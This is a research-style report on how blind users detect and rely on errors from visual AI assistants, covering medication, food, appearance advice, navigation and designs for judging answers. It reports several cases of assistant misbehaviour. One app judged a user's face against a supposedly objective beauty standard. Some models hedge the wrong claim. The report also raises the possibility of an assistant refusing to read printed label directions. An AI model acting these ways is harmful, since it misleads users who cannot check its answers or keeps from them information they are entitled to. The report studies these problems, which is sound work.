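The evidence also comes from small groups of fairly experienced people. All 20 VisionPal participants were expert users of visual assistants, and several of MacLeod's six had technical backgrounds. Beginners might miss more errors because they don't know an app's weak spots, but they might also be more careful because they haven't learned to trust it through years of good answers. These samples can't show which effect is stronger.

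Users also lose out when they reject correct answers. Alharbi and colleagues note that people who can't detect errors may trust a tool too much or abandon it altogether. But participants in the grocery test rejected very few correct labels, so under-reliance was a minor problem. More doubt would have done them little harm wherever a quick and effective check was available.

### Which missed errors count

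Whether a missed error amounts to over-reliance depends mainly on two things. Either the user had a reason to doubt that particular answer, or the stakes were high enough to justify checking any answer of that kind. In both cases a workable check also has to be within reach. Applied to some of the examples, this gives:

| Wrong answer | Reason to doubt it | Possible harm | Available check | Over-reliance? |
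|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola labeled as Diet Coke | None by touch | The wrong drink | A sip | No |
| Clinton photo captioned as a skateboarder | Poor fit and low stated confidence | Embarrassment | Asking her daughter | Yes, if she shares it |
| 200 mg dose read as 100 mg | None in the answer | A double dose | Calling a pharmacist | Yes, if the user takes it unchecked |
| Chart with its edge cut off | AI often gets charts wrong | A misleading report | Asking a colleague | Yes, if it goes out unchecked |

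The first row would change for someone with diabetes, who might have good reason to make sure before drinking.

The dose is the most contentious case because nothing about the answer sounds wrong. It would be unfair to blame the user for missing a warning the assistant never gave. But they know they are asking about medicine, which is reason enough to check with someone else, however confident the answer sounds.

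By this standard, the studies contain many missed errors but fewer clear cases of over-reliance. Researchers seldom record what was at stake or which checks were available. In the grocery test nothing was at stake, so participants had no reason to spend a minute checking that a can was apricot. They might be more careful with their own medicine. However, they knew researchers were testing them on errors, which probably made them more alert than they would be in everyday use.

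### Do people check less as errors become rarer?

Blind users probably check an assistant less when it makes fewer errors, although none of these studies tested this by giving them assistants with different error rates. The VisionPal participant who stopped cross-checking is one example. Another is a man in Hong and Kacorri's interviews who rarely verified the results of Google's Lookout app "because it's pretty accurate."

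Research on other kinds of monitoring suggests the same. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes in its background section that people watching for a rare signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. The parallel is loose, because asking an app about a can of soup doesn't involve watching a screen for hours. Fatigue matters less in that case, but expecting few errors could still make users less likely to notice one.

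Sighted people's habits are only a rough comparison. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least sometimes, for example by comparing it with other online sources.

Comparing this survey with Hong and Kacorri's interviews, where in nine of 20 cases participants never verified an app's results, doesn't show that blind people check less. The survey covered the general public and all kinds of generative AI, including text that anyone can look up. The interviews covered 12 people and camera apps, and no search engine can tell a user what is in a particular can. Both studies also rely on people's own accounts, and "some of the time" could mean every day or twice a year.

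When errors are rare, it is also hard to measure how many of them people miss. The grocery test produced 88 wrong labels in 360 trials. With an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time, researchers would need about 4,400 trials to collect as many. Planting errors, as *EduPanel* did, would be better, but if researchers plant them often, the test no longer shows what happens when errors are rare.

A run of correct answers is weaker evidence of an assistant's accuracy than it feels to the user. Suppose someone cross-checks 20 answers and all are right. An assistant with a 22% error rate would produce such a run less than 1% of the time, so the user can fairly conclude that theirs is more accurate than that. But an assistant with a 5% error rate would produce it 36% of the time, and someone who asks that assistant ten questions a day will get a wrong answer every other day on average.

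The run is also informative only about similar questions. A user who came to trust VisionPal by checking its opening descriptions would have been badly prepared for its much less accurate answers about labels. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues don't report which kinds of answers their participant had been cross-checking, or whether she accepted more wrong answers after she stopped checking.

Checking less may still be reasonable. By the rule given earlier, the value of a check falls in proportion to the error rate. A better assistant can therefore raise the over-reliance rate and still leave the user better off, as an example with 1,000 answers shows:

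| | Older assistant, some checking | Better assistant, same checking | Better assistant, no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 220 | 20 | 20 |
| Over-reliance rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 110 | 10 | 20 |

The user in the last column misses every error but accepts far fewer wrong answers than the user of the older assistant. The over-reliance rate is therefore a poor way to compare assistants of different accuracy unless the number of errors is reported with it.

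The table counts all errors as equally harmful, but some may do more harm than others. If people respond to a better assistant by asking it riskier questions, the gain shrinks. It disappears once the average accepted error does 5.5 times as much harm as before (110 divided by 20). The increase in harm could easily be larger than that for someone who used to ask only about soup and now asks about pills without checking.

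## What happens when users ask for advice?

In the exchanges that researchers and journalists have recorded, visual AI assistants freely gave opinions about clothes and faces, but Be My AI referred people who asked about medicines to a professional. Few recorded questions ask for advice (at most two of 80 in the VisionPal pilot). Individual cases can show how advice goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it causes harm.

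An assistant can describe a photo correctly and still give bad advice, because advice depends on outside knowledge and the user's circumstances as well as what the photo shows.

In the Maryland lab session, a woman who wanted to eat fewer carbohydrates and more protein asked Be My AI how many grams of protein a food contained. The researchers encouraged her to state her goal, so she asked, "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?" The app could answer her first question by reading a number off the package, but the answer to the second also depended on how much carbohydrate such a diet allows, how strict she was and what else she was eating that day. Asking this way might save her some arithmetic, but a bare "yes" would leave out the number, so she couldn't notice if the app had misread it.

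### The Tylenol question

A 72-year-old woman with no light perception asked VisionPal how much Tylenol she should take. Tylenol is an American brand of acetaminophen, a painkiller known elsewhere as paracetamol, which can damage the liver in large doses. Her question has three parts:

| Part | What the assistant needs | How it can go wrong | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | A clear view of the name, strength and directions | It reads 500 mg as 325 mg | Any sighted person |
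| Knowing the safe dose | The printed directions or sound medical knowledge | It gives the dose for a different product | A pharmacist |
| Knowing the person | Her age, health and other medicines | She already takes a cold remedy with the same ingredient | A pharmacist or doctor who asks her |

VisionPal did not give GPT-4o her medical history or age. Unless she mentioned them herself, the model could only give a dose for a typical adult.

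Users can also find it hard to tell whether a dose comes from the label or from the model's general knowledge, because the answer may sound much the same either way. Painkiller packages usually have printed directions, which a model can read out if they are in the photo. If the photo shows only the front of the bottle, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, as ChatGPT did when it listed the usual ingredients of a seasoning.

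As an invented example, suppose an assistant reads the label correctly 95% of the time and knows the right general dose 95% of the time, and that the general dose suits 90% of the people who ask. If these are independent and all three have to hold, the advice is right 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 81% of the time. Perfect label reading would raise that only to about 86%, so better vision alone can't make the advice reliable.

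Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues don't report what VisionPal told her. They graded seven of the answers to her nine questions as correct, one as partly correct and one as wrong, but don't say which. They write that participants trusted the app when "receiving medical dosage advice," which suggests that it named a dose. It is not known whether she took that dose.

A pharmacist could have answered all three parts of the question in one call, if the user could say which product she had. A sighted volunteer could have confirmed the strength on the bottle, but would have had no more information about her liver than the app had.

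### When the assistant refers the user to a professional

Several participants in the Maryland study asked Be My AI for advice on medications, and it directed them to professionals. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues call this appropriate, though they discuss it among the interactions that failed. Both judgments seem fair. A referral can't misstate a dose, and it points the user to someone who can ask about their other medicines. But it leaves the user without an answer, which matters when the pharmacy is closed.

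After a referral, the user can still ask the assistant to read the printed directions word for word, which is a reading task rather than a request for advice, and check the reading in the usual ways. If the assistant refuses that too, it withholds information a sighted person could read off the box.

Some participants were more cautious than the app. Two preferred to get sighted help with medicines rather than risk an error. For high-stakes text such as medication labels and medical reports, participants either wanted a sighted person to confirm the answer or compared answers from several AI tools. Comparing tools can expose a misread label, but two chatbots can easily give the same standard dose when it is wrong for the person asking.

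It would be unwise to count on a referral from every assistant, given that VisionPal seems to have answered the Tylenol question.

Supplements are harder to judge in one respect. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give the example "Will this supplement help me?" The label lists the ingredients, but answering the question also requires knowing what medical research has found about them and whether the user lacks them. The user may never find out if the advice was wrong, because if they feel better after a month, they can't tell whether the supplement was the reason.

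### Food safety and cooking

One VisionPal user asked, "Is my sausage well-cooked?" A photo can show only the outside of the sausage or a cut surface, and the color doesn't establish that the middle got hot enough to be safe. The app could therefore describe the sausage accurately and still give dangerous advice. A talking thermometer is a better check than a sighted helper's opinion because it measures the temperature inside the sausage and can be used without sight.

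A Maryland participant who photographed sausages wanted the assistant to go beyond describing them and say, for example, that they still looked pink and needed about five more minutes. That would be useful, but a photo doesn't show the remaining cooking time, which depends on the heat of the pan and the thickness of the meat. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues note that current models are poor at estimating how long things take.

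Sometimes the advice is wrong because the assistant misreads text. Be My AI told one woman that her bag of salad had expired in February 2024. "I knew it couldn't be that old," she said. If she had asked whether to throw the salad away and heard only "yes," she couldn't have used the date to spot the mistake.

Another participant, who wanted to know whether her dough was ready, asked Be My AI a series of descriptive questions and judged for herself instead of asking for a verdict. She called breaking a task down like this "the only way" to be sure that an answer was completely correct. This is too optimistic, because every answer still comes from the same model and may rest on the same photo. But her method protects her if the model is wrong about how to tell when dough is ready, and she can compare its description with how the dough feels.

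A user on X took a similar approach with eggs in a frying pan, in an exchange collected by Xie and colleagues. Be My AI gave a detailed description that didn't address the user's concern, so the user asked whether there were any eggshells. That is a question of fact, and the user could check the answer reasonably well by running a fork through the eggs.

### Clothing and the "virtual mirror"

Be My AI gave advice about appearance much more freely. Xie and colleagues report that it assessed makeup and recommended outfits based on colors and patterns. One man used it to choose a tie to go with his shirt, and a woman had it check the color, placement and overall balance of her makeup. A Maryland participant wanted it to volunteer suggestions, such as telling her that her outfit matched but a red shirt would look better.

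Other users did not want this kind of advice. One woman told Xie and colleagues, "I'm not gonna trust AI with my fashion yet," and another felt more confident asking a sighted person. Both did use the app to identify colors and patterns.

That seems a sensible distinction, although it isn't always sharp. Whether a shirt is navy or black is a fact, and a sighted friend can correct a mistake. Whether it flatters someone is partly taste, so a friend's disagreement doesn't prove the assistant wrong, though it may still be worth knowing. Saying that two items match involves both fact and taste, so a bad answer could come from poor style judgment or a misread color. Asking what color each item is first helps separate the two.

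Appearance advice also covers faces and bodies. Vision Australia (2026), an organization for blind and low-vision people, describes "AI mirror" apps that comment on users' makeup, outfits, hair and face shape. Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, wrote the best-known account, a BBC article about using Be My Eyes as a virtual mirror. *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of her article, reports that the app criticized her skin while she was using it to apply skin-care products. The app also suggested that her face might come closer to what is "objectively considered beautiful in your culture" if her jaw were less elongated.

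Costabel could perhaps have asked someone to check what the app said about the shape of her jaw. The rest of the answer was a judgment presented as fact. A standard of beauty isn't objective just because it is called that, and neither she nor anyone else could check the judgment against the photo. A sighted person who got the same comment could look in a mirror and reject it.

The article also describes a 20-year-old blind man who used an AI model to choose photos for a dating profile. The model's descriptions of his hair color and expressions didn't match how he understood himself, and he said this can make a person feel insecure. A friend could easily check his hair color, but he may not have wanted to show a friend his dating photos, and privacy is one of the main reasons to ask an app instead.

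Psychologists worry that AI assessments of beauty can contribute to depression and anxiety. Helena Lewis-Smith of the University of Bristol points out that blind people can now compare themselves both with descriptions of other people's photos and with what an AI might consider the perfect version of them. The concern is plausible but rests on interviews and expert opinion rather than measured effects in blind users. Vision Australia says research into the apps' impact is under way.

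Asking an app can also help, because without one, a blind person depends on other people's opinions of how they look, and those people can be tactless, biased or too polite. Costabel's interviewees often found using an app this way both empowering and disorienting.

It is unclear how common these requests are. The head of Envision was surprised by how many customers used its assistant for makeup and outfits, and said their first question is often how they look. In the VisionPal study, personal appearance was the goal in only 2.3% of uses, and people mostly asked factual questions, such as whether a face mask was on properly. Participants knew researchers would see their photos, which probably kept some selfies out of the diaries.

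### Movement and street crossing

In *Smart glasses find purpose among blind users*, Urbain (2026) gives "Does this bus go to my neighborhood?" as an example of what blind wearers want to know. A wrong answer to that question may delay them by an hour, but a wrong answer at a street crossing could kill them.

One VisionPal participant with low vision tried the app on a crossing light. Even if the app reads the light correctly, the answer to "Can I cross now?" also depends on turning traffic, the user's walking speed and how long the light will stay on. By the time the user has taken a photo and listened to the reply, the reply is also several seconds out of date. Live video shortens this delay but doesn't remove it.

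The Maryland participants were mostly wary. One woman said she wouldn't use Be My AI on the street because it would distract her from her surroundings. Another preferred human help when traffic cones blocked her path. But a third participant trusted the app to tell her whether a sidewalk was clear. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues group this with low-stakes tasks, which seems to understate the risk, since a missed obstacle can cause a fall or push someone into the road.

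Be My AI tended to avoid guessing distances and measurements, even when a user asked it to guess how deep the snow was. This caution is frustrating for someone choosing boots, but more understandable when the user is deciding whether to step forward.

Indoors, people can test directions as they go. One participant looked for an exit door with the app and her cane, and called the process "all trial and error." If the app sent her toward a wall, she could detect it with her cane. Trial and error is unsafe at a busy crossing, where a single error could be fatal. Users there can listen to the traffic, use an audible signal if the crossing has one, or ask someone nearby, all without the assistant.

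Developers give similar warnings. In LexisNexis's version of Urbain's story (2026), Envision's Mahadevan says the company doesn't recommend smart glasses as a primary navigation tool, because even a small margin of error can have serious consequences. Mark Morad, the blind developer of the description app ScribeMe, warns against using it as a standalone navigation or safety system, according to Képernyőidő's *Egy vak fiatal fejlesztett MI-appot, amely elmondja, mi történik a felhasználó körül* (2026).

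Users also can't take an assistant's silence about hazards as a sign that they are safe. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026) reports that major commercial systems lack a function that interrupts an answer to warn of a hazard. A user who asks about a shop sign may therefore get a description of the sign without a warning about the open cellar door in front of it.

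### Do people follow the advice?

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured how often blind users follow a visual assistant's advice. The nearest evidence comes from the general public. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute text conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those in the advice groups said they had followed its advice.

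In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice from their chat about hobbies. Part of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how readily people say yes to such a question, or how easy some of the advice was to follow. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of what the advice conversations added.

Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. A visual assistant that knows someone's age and medicines could give better advice, but people may also follow its mistakes more often.

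In the trial, Luettgau and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the model's messages, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. Participants were therefore mostly following reasonable suggestions. The trial doesn't show whether they would have rejected bad ones, so it doesn't measure over-reliance.

Applying the 75.6% to blind users of visual assistants would also be a mistake, because the trial used typed conversations and relied on people's own reports of what they did. Blind users may be more skeptical after years of dealing with bad descriptions, or more likely to follow advice because checking it takes more work. The bigger difference is that someone who photographs a pill bottle relies on the assistant for the facts as well as the advice, while someone who types out a problem at work already knows the facts and can notice if the chatbot gets them wrong.

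People seem to pay attention to the reasons they hear. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the justification was poor. This should partly protect them from bad reasoning, but less from a misread label. If the doctor prescribed 200 mg, "Take two, because each tablet is 100 mg" is good reasoning, but it results in a double dose if the assistant misread the label and each tablet is 200 mg.

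## Which designs help users judge an answer?

The best-tested design shows users where several AI models disagree about a picture. In an experiment, 15 blind people pointed out about five times as many errors with this design as with a single description, although it also showed them more errors. The evidence for confidence scores, camera guidance and most other ideas comes largely from interviews, which can show what users want but not whether they would catch more mistakes.

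A design helps users judge answers if it leads them to reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Making users trust every answer less isn't enough. If an app began every reply with "This may be wrong," users who heeded the warning would accept fewer errors, but they would also reject right answers or spend time checking them. In the grocery test, if users had rejected a random share of the labels they accepted, they would have lost about six right labels for each extra error they caught.

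### Nine descriptions of one picture

Many blind users already run a photo through several apps and compare the results. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) automated this comparison in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Their system sent each picture, with a question, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then split the nine descriptions into single facts, such as "the shirt is red," and grouped the facts about the same thing.

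It used these groups to generate a merged description, which joined conflicting claims with "or" and noted how many times each model gave each one. It also generated a shorter summary of the models' agreements, their disagreements and the details that came from only one model.

Nine of the participants were totally blind and six could perceive some light. All had used AI image descriptions before. Each person judged three pictures with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the merged description and summary. The researchers chose pictures that the models were likely to get wrong or describe differently, including a map crowded with numbers, a washing machine's control panel, a poor photo of medication, and an outfit that might or might not match.

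Participants had up to four minutes per picture to flag anything unreliable, meaning anything false, impossible to tell from the picture, or a matter of opinion. The researchers then checked the first two kinds of flag against the picture.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False flags | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of these flags that were correct | 78% | 80% | 88% |
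| Average perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People given a single description flagged about one claim for every two pictures. More than half of those flags were complaints about missing detail, which are reasonable but do little to identify false statements.

The rating of 5.78 is surprisingly high because the same people, before the experiment, had rated the reliability of AI image descriptions in general at only 4.56 out of 7. They trusted the individual descriptions more than they said they trusted such descriptions overall, even though the pictures were deliberately difficult.

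### Better judgment or more doubt?

The extra descriptions seem to have directed participants' doubt toward false claims. If they had only made participants more doubtful, participants would have flagged true and false claims more or less indiscriminately, and a smaller share of their flags would have been correct. That share hardly changed with the list and rose with the merged version. The rise could be chance, since so few flags were wrong, but there is no sign of a fall.

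The study shows less clearly how much better people became at catching errors, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. In one of the researchers' examples, the merged description gives a coffee table a marble, glass or wood top. Presumably at least two of those materials are wrong, whereas a single description would probably have named only one. Chen and colleagues counted the claims that people flagged but not the errors they missed, so we can't calculate an over-reliance rate from their results or infer from the fivefold increase in correct flags that people missed a fifth as many errors.

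The drop in perceived reliability is also hard to interpret. Descriptions of these pictures probably deserved lower ratings, but a good design should leave trust high when the description is right, and the experiment had no easy pictures to test this. At least one participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on the map as doubtful because only some of the models had mentioned the country.

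Participants relied almost entirely on disagreement between the models, which was the reason for 112 of the 118 flags they raised with the merged version, including flags on matters of opinion. They therefore had little protection against mistakes that all three models made, which happen because separately trained models share some weaknesses. The models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes on clear pictures, so they should disagree less often, and shared mistakes may make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

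Still, users can learn what to check from a disagreement between models. When the models described a medicine bottle differently, one participant pointed out that he could tell whether it was square or round by holding it, and would then be biased against the model that had gotten the shape wrong. This inference is sensible but weak, since a model can misjudge a bottle's shape and still read its label correctly.

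Users can't check a medication dose by feeling the bottle. An answer of "6 mg or 8 mg" gives them a reason to call a pharmacist, which a confident "6 mg" does not.

### Time and vote counts

The researchers didn't measure how long people took, so the experiment can't show whether the extra information was worth the wait. As a rough illustration, at 300 words per minute, nine 100-word descriptions take three minutes to hear and one takes 20 seconds. By the rule given earlier, if the error rate is 2% and a mistake wastes an hour, a check that catches half of errors is worth only 36 seconds. Nine descriptions would take far too long, but a 40-word summary of the disagreements would take eight seconds and could easily be worthwhile.

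Participants' preferences fit this calculation. Eleven of the 15 ranked the summary first, and 13 found the list too much to process. Screen reader users hear two paragraphs one after the other and have to remember the differences, while a sighted reader can glance back and forth. Even the merged description overwhelmed three participants.

People disagreed about how the system should indicate how well each fact was supported. Five preferred to hear which models had stated the fact, four preferred a percentage, four wanted no indicator, and two preferred phrases such as "moderately supported." The percentages are easy to misread. In the coffee table example, "glass (33%)" means that three of the nine descriptions mentioned glass, not that "glass" has a one-in-three chance of being right.

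All three of those descriptions came from Claude. GPT-4o answered marble every time, and Gemini answered marble twice and wood once. A model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so three answers of glass from Claude are little more evidence than one. Users can notice this if the design names the models, but not if it shows only a percentage.

When participants could choose their own pictures, 14 of the 18 they submitted involved high stakes, such as the dose of a medicine, a wounded finger or the path of a tornado. People also valued the comparison for questions of taste, where disagreement doesn't mean that any model is wrong. An assistant's verdict on clothes can depend on how the question is worded. In Chen and colleagues' example, Gemini's answer to "Do they match?" was that the clothes didn't really match, but its answer to whether they went well together was that they were a fairly standard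 casual combination. A user who hears only one of these answers can't know that a slightly different question would have reversed it.

### Confidence scores and careful wording

An assistant could also state how likely each answer is to be right. Alharbi's participants had mixed opinions about this. One, whose app had identified their cat as a rattlesnake, thought "10% rattlesnake" would at least have made some sense of the mistake, since the fur might look a bit like a snake. Another wanted a confidence score for scanned documents, to know when to find a person to read the page instead.

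Others saw little use for it. "Either it's working or it's not working," said one, who had too much going on to study explanations. Another objected that an app can't calculate its accuracy without comparing its output with the original document. That is true of any single answer, but developers can test a model on many photos with known answers and measure how often it is right at each confidence score. The scores are calibrated if they match those rates, so that answers scored 80% are right 80% of the time.

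Calibration alone doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant gets 78 of 100 answers right and reports 78% confidence every time. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but a user who can check only 30 answers has to pick them at random and will find about seven of the 22 errors.

Now suppose the assistant reports 94% confidence for 70 answers, of which four are wrong, and 40% for the other 30, of which 18 are wrong. It is just as accurate overall, but a user who checks the 30 low-confidence answers will find 18 of the 22 errors.

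Confidence scores can be hard to provide because companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal the probabilities behind its output. With a single score for a whole paragraph, users also can't tell which part is doubtful. For example, a model may correctly identify a bar chart but get the highest price on it wrong. One of Alharbi's participants wanted the app to mark the uncertain text in a document with a word such as "possible" instead of a number.

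Hedged wording can show which claim is in doubt, but models sometimes hedge the wrong one. In the experiment on variations, one description said that a card "appears to be" a baseball card but stated without a hedge that it was from the Phillies. A participant asked why only the first claim was hedged. The researchers' caption for the picture identifies a Padres player, so the model had hedged the correct claim instead of the wrong one.

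Another participant found a chart description very reliable because it contained no phrases like "perhaps" or "there may be," but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. If users learn to treat hedging as a sign of error, they may also treat its absence as a sign of accuracy, so a model that hedges unpredictably can mislead them both when it hedges and when it doesn't.

MacLeod and colleagues' caption experiment suggests that the wording of a confidence estimate has only a small effect on trust.

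Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that assistants seldom say they are unsure partly because of how they are trained. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to dislike "I am unsure." But one VisionPal participant wanted the app to say "I can't be too sure" and then give its best guess.

Commercial apps give users little help judging an answer. In 2024, Alharbi and colleagues wrote that these apps didn't include confidence ratings. A review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial systems still lack reliability cues for individual answers, according to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues*. The review proposes a framework that adapts to the user's task. That makes sense for reliability cues, since a warning that is useful for a medicine label may be a nuisance for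 a holiday photo.

### Why heatmaps don't work

Heatmaps, a common way to explain an image model's output, color the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer. If an assistant reads a dose from a bottle, a sighted user can see whether the colored area covers the dose or the barcode. The user needs to see both the coloring and the picture underneath, so a heatmap is useless to someone who can't see either.

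Reading the heatmap aloud wouldn't fix this, because "The answer depends mainly on the upper left of the image" means little to someone who doesn't know what is there. Someone with low vision may be able to see the colored area but not read the small print beneath it that they need to check.

An explanation would be more useful if it referred to something the user can test without sight. For example, the assistant could say that it read the dose from the side of the bottle facing the camera, just below a raised seam. If the user feels no seam there, something is wrong. However, a model can make up an explanation as easily as an answer, and a detailed explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing.

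Sound and vibration are other options. Chen and colleagues suggest that an app could read less certain statements at a lower volume, but their prototype used only text, which most participants found sufficient. One participant, who had struggled with a Seeing AI feature that turns darkness into sound, strongly preferred words.

### Exploring by touch and hearing it another way

ImageExplorer, a research system from 2022, let blind people explore a picture by touch in several layers of detail instead of only listening to a caption. This can expose contradictions. If a caption describes a man riding a horse but the user finds the man beside the horse, either the caption or the layout must be wrong.

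In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) summarize the system as making blind participants more skeptical of AI errors. A good design also has to keep users believing correct captions. If an AI model supplies both the caption and the labels under the user's finger, it can make the same mistake in both.

Kim and colleagues studied a harder task, understanding a detailed shape from words alone. Kim is a blind engineer who uses spoken descriptions to create and edit 3D models. In the main study, ten blind and low-vision people asked about 3D models such as a dragon, a skull and the US Supreme Court building. Sighted researchers acted as an AI assistant and read answers from error-free scripts. Participants used clay to show the shape as they understood it, rated their confidence, and then asked for one change to the 3D model.

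Even with error-free descriptions, people misunderstood a great deal, and their confidence was a poor guide to how well they had understood. Two participants rated their confidence at 7 out of 7 for both of their models, but all four of their clay replicas scored 1 for both structure and detail, the lowest mark anyone received. Another participant rated her confidence at 2 and scored 6 for structure. These comparisons are rough, since a single researcher scored the replicas and some people are better at working with clay. They suggest that an assistant can be right while the user misunderstands the scene, so accuracy scores and confidence ratings can both fail to reveal the problem.

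Five of the ten participants tested their understanding by proposing a description and comparing it with the reply. One asked whether an animal's tails were attached to each other or to its back. The researchers could only repeat their scripts or decline to add to them, so they never simply agreed. A real assistant might simply agree, for the same reasons that leading questions are a weak test.

Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that assistants describe the same feature in several ways without waiting for the user to guess. An assistant might describe a shape in geometric terms and then compare it to a familiar object. If the two descriptions make the user picture different shapes, one of them is wrong or unclear. The study couldn't test whether this exposes AI mistakes, because its scripts contained no mistakes. Extra descriptions also take longer to listen to, and participants already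 found the opening descriptions overwhelming. One said it might take three pages of text to learn what a sighted person gets in 15 seconds.

Omissions also caused trouble. One participant assumed that the dragon had no claws because nobody had mentioned any, and discovered the omission only when he wanted to add some. An assistant could reduce this problem by stating which parts it hasn't described or can't make out. This is a more precise cue than a general warning because it wouldn't lower trust in what the assistant does describe.

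### Guidance before the answer

Camera guidance helps the user take a better photo before the assistant answers. This mainly reduces the assistant's mistakes, but it can also help people judge an answer by telling them how good the photo was. One of Alharbi's participants wondered whether errors came from the AI or from their own picture-taking. A user who hears that a label in their photo is blurred has a reason to doubt the assistant's reading of it.

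In the collection of product photos that Garg and colleagues assembled, a warning about photo quality would have appeared on most of the photos that GPT-4.1 got wrong, if the app could spot flaws as well as the people who labeled the photos. Photos with any flaw made up 61% of the collection and accounted for 96% of the errors. Photos with several flaws made up 36% and accounted for about 69%. GPT-4.1 still answered correctly for about three-quarters of the flawed photos, so the best response to a warning is usually to take another photo, not to reject the answer. These shares would differ in everyday use because the researchers selected the photos by quality.

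Existing camera guidance is often hard to follow. Seeing AI's document mode announces which edges of the page are visible, but users have to work out which way to move. One of Alharbi's participants compared it to a game in which correcting one edge could make another disappear. Another preferred Aira's trained interpreters, who tell users to go left, go right or move closer to the screen. Participants also wanted guidance that suits the object, such as being told to rotate a bottle when the text runs around its side. Google's Guided Vision now gives spoken camera directions of this kind, but published results don't show whether they help users catch errors.

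### The original text and a human helper

Reading out the exact text alongside a summary would expose misinterpretations. Seeing AI misread a paperwork deadline for one of Alharbi's participants, who would have known from hearing "10/01" that the date could mean two things.

Exact text doesn't help when the model misreads the characters. If it reads 200 mg as 100 mg, the "exact" text will also give 100 mg. Raw text can also be hard to use. When a participant tried to follow a recipe on a brownie box, the app mixed lines of the recipe with nutrition facts. A summary could separate the two, with the original wording available for any important number or date. Some VisionPal users already started conversations to have a label read word for word. It isn't known whether this makes them better at spotting errors, but it takes little extra effort if the app offers it only for the relevant line.

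Handing a question to a sighted person brings in new evidence, which none of the wording changes do. Users can also question a human helper more freely. One of Alharbi's participants described asking whether a blue item was dark or light, then asking further questions to refine the answer. To help users decide when to call a volunteer, the app needs some sign of which answers are doubtful, such as a low confidence score, a disagreement between models or a blurred photo. In the example of the 30 low-scoring answers, an app that suggested a hand-off for each would bring in a person for 18 of the 22 errors, but would also lead to 12 unnecessary calls.

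### The nine behaviors proposed for VisionPal

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviors that make up a "visual assistant" skill. Developers could train models to follow these behaviors, ask for them in a model's instructions, or let users adjust them in an app's settings.

| Behavior | What the assistant would do | How it might help users judge |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral factual communication | Describe a pizza without calling it delicious-looking | Keeps opinions out of descriptions |
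| Adaptive communication | Agree with the user on length, vocabulary and signals | Leaves less text to compare |
| Goal-oriented collaboration | Ask about the user's goal and confirm it | Makes it less likely to omit what matters |
| Content quality guidance | Explain how to move the camera or object | Reveals a poor photo |
| Comprehensive information | Give a best guess with a caveat instead of leaving it out | Fills gaps, but adds guesses |
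| Contextual self-awareness | Remember the user's abilities and situation | Could suggest checks the user can do |
| Privacy protection | Warn the user that an address is in view | No direct help |
| Transparent uncertainty | State its confidence and limits | Shows which answers to check, if accurate |
| Graceful hand-off | Refer the user to a specialist or other source | Brings in new evidence |

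The researchers didn't test any of these designs in VisionPal. They based the designs on what participants did and wanted, and on earlier studies, many of them about how sighted helpers work with blind people. Transparent uncertainty has the most experimental evidence, but MacLeod and colleagues measured trust in captions, and Chen and colleagues tested disagreement between models rather than a model's own stated confidence. Some apps already offer guidance or a hand-off, which shows these behaviors are feasible but not that they improve users' judgment.

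Some of the examples would be more useful than others. In the one for transparent uncertainty, the assistant says it is moderately confident that some fruits are ripe and tells the user to check their softness and smell. This is useful advice because the user can do both without sight and without relying on the model. In the one for comprehensive information, the assistant identifies a chocolate cake and tells the user to check the nutrition label for nuts. This is less useful because a blind person would probably have to ask the same assistant to read the label.

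Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also suggest that assistants adapt as trust grows, by prompting users to verify less often after many accurate answers. This would save time on routine questions, but users who have stopped checking are the most likely to miss the next mistake. Adapting the prompts to the stakes and the quality of the photo would be safer than adapting them to the user's trust.

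## Who can oversee an assistant whose users cannot see its errors?

Users, sighted helpers, developers and regulators can each oversee a visual AI assistant only in part. Human oversight means noticing an error, correcting or overriding the answer, and getting the underlying fault fixed. Users often can't tell that an answer is wrong, though they can always ignore it. Developers can fix the model but aren't there when it misreads a label.

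| | Notice the error | Correct or override it | Get it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Often not | Yes, by ignoring the answer | Only by reporting it |
| Sighted helper | Yes, if they look at the object | Yes, by telling the user | Only by reporting it |
| Developer | Later, from tests and reports | Rarely in time | Yes |
| Regulator | Later, from complaints and incident reports | No | By requiring changes |

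### Users and sighted helpers

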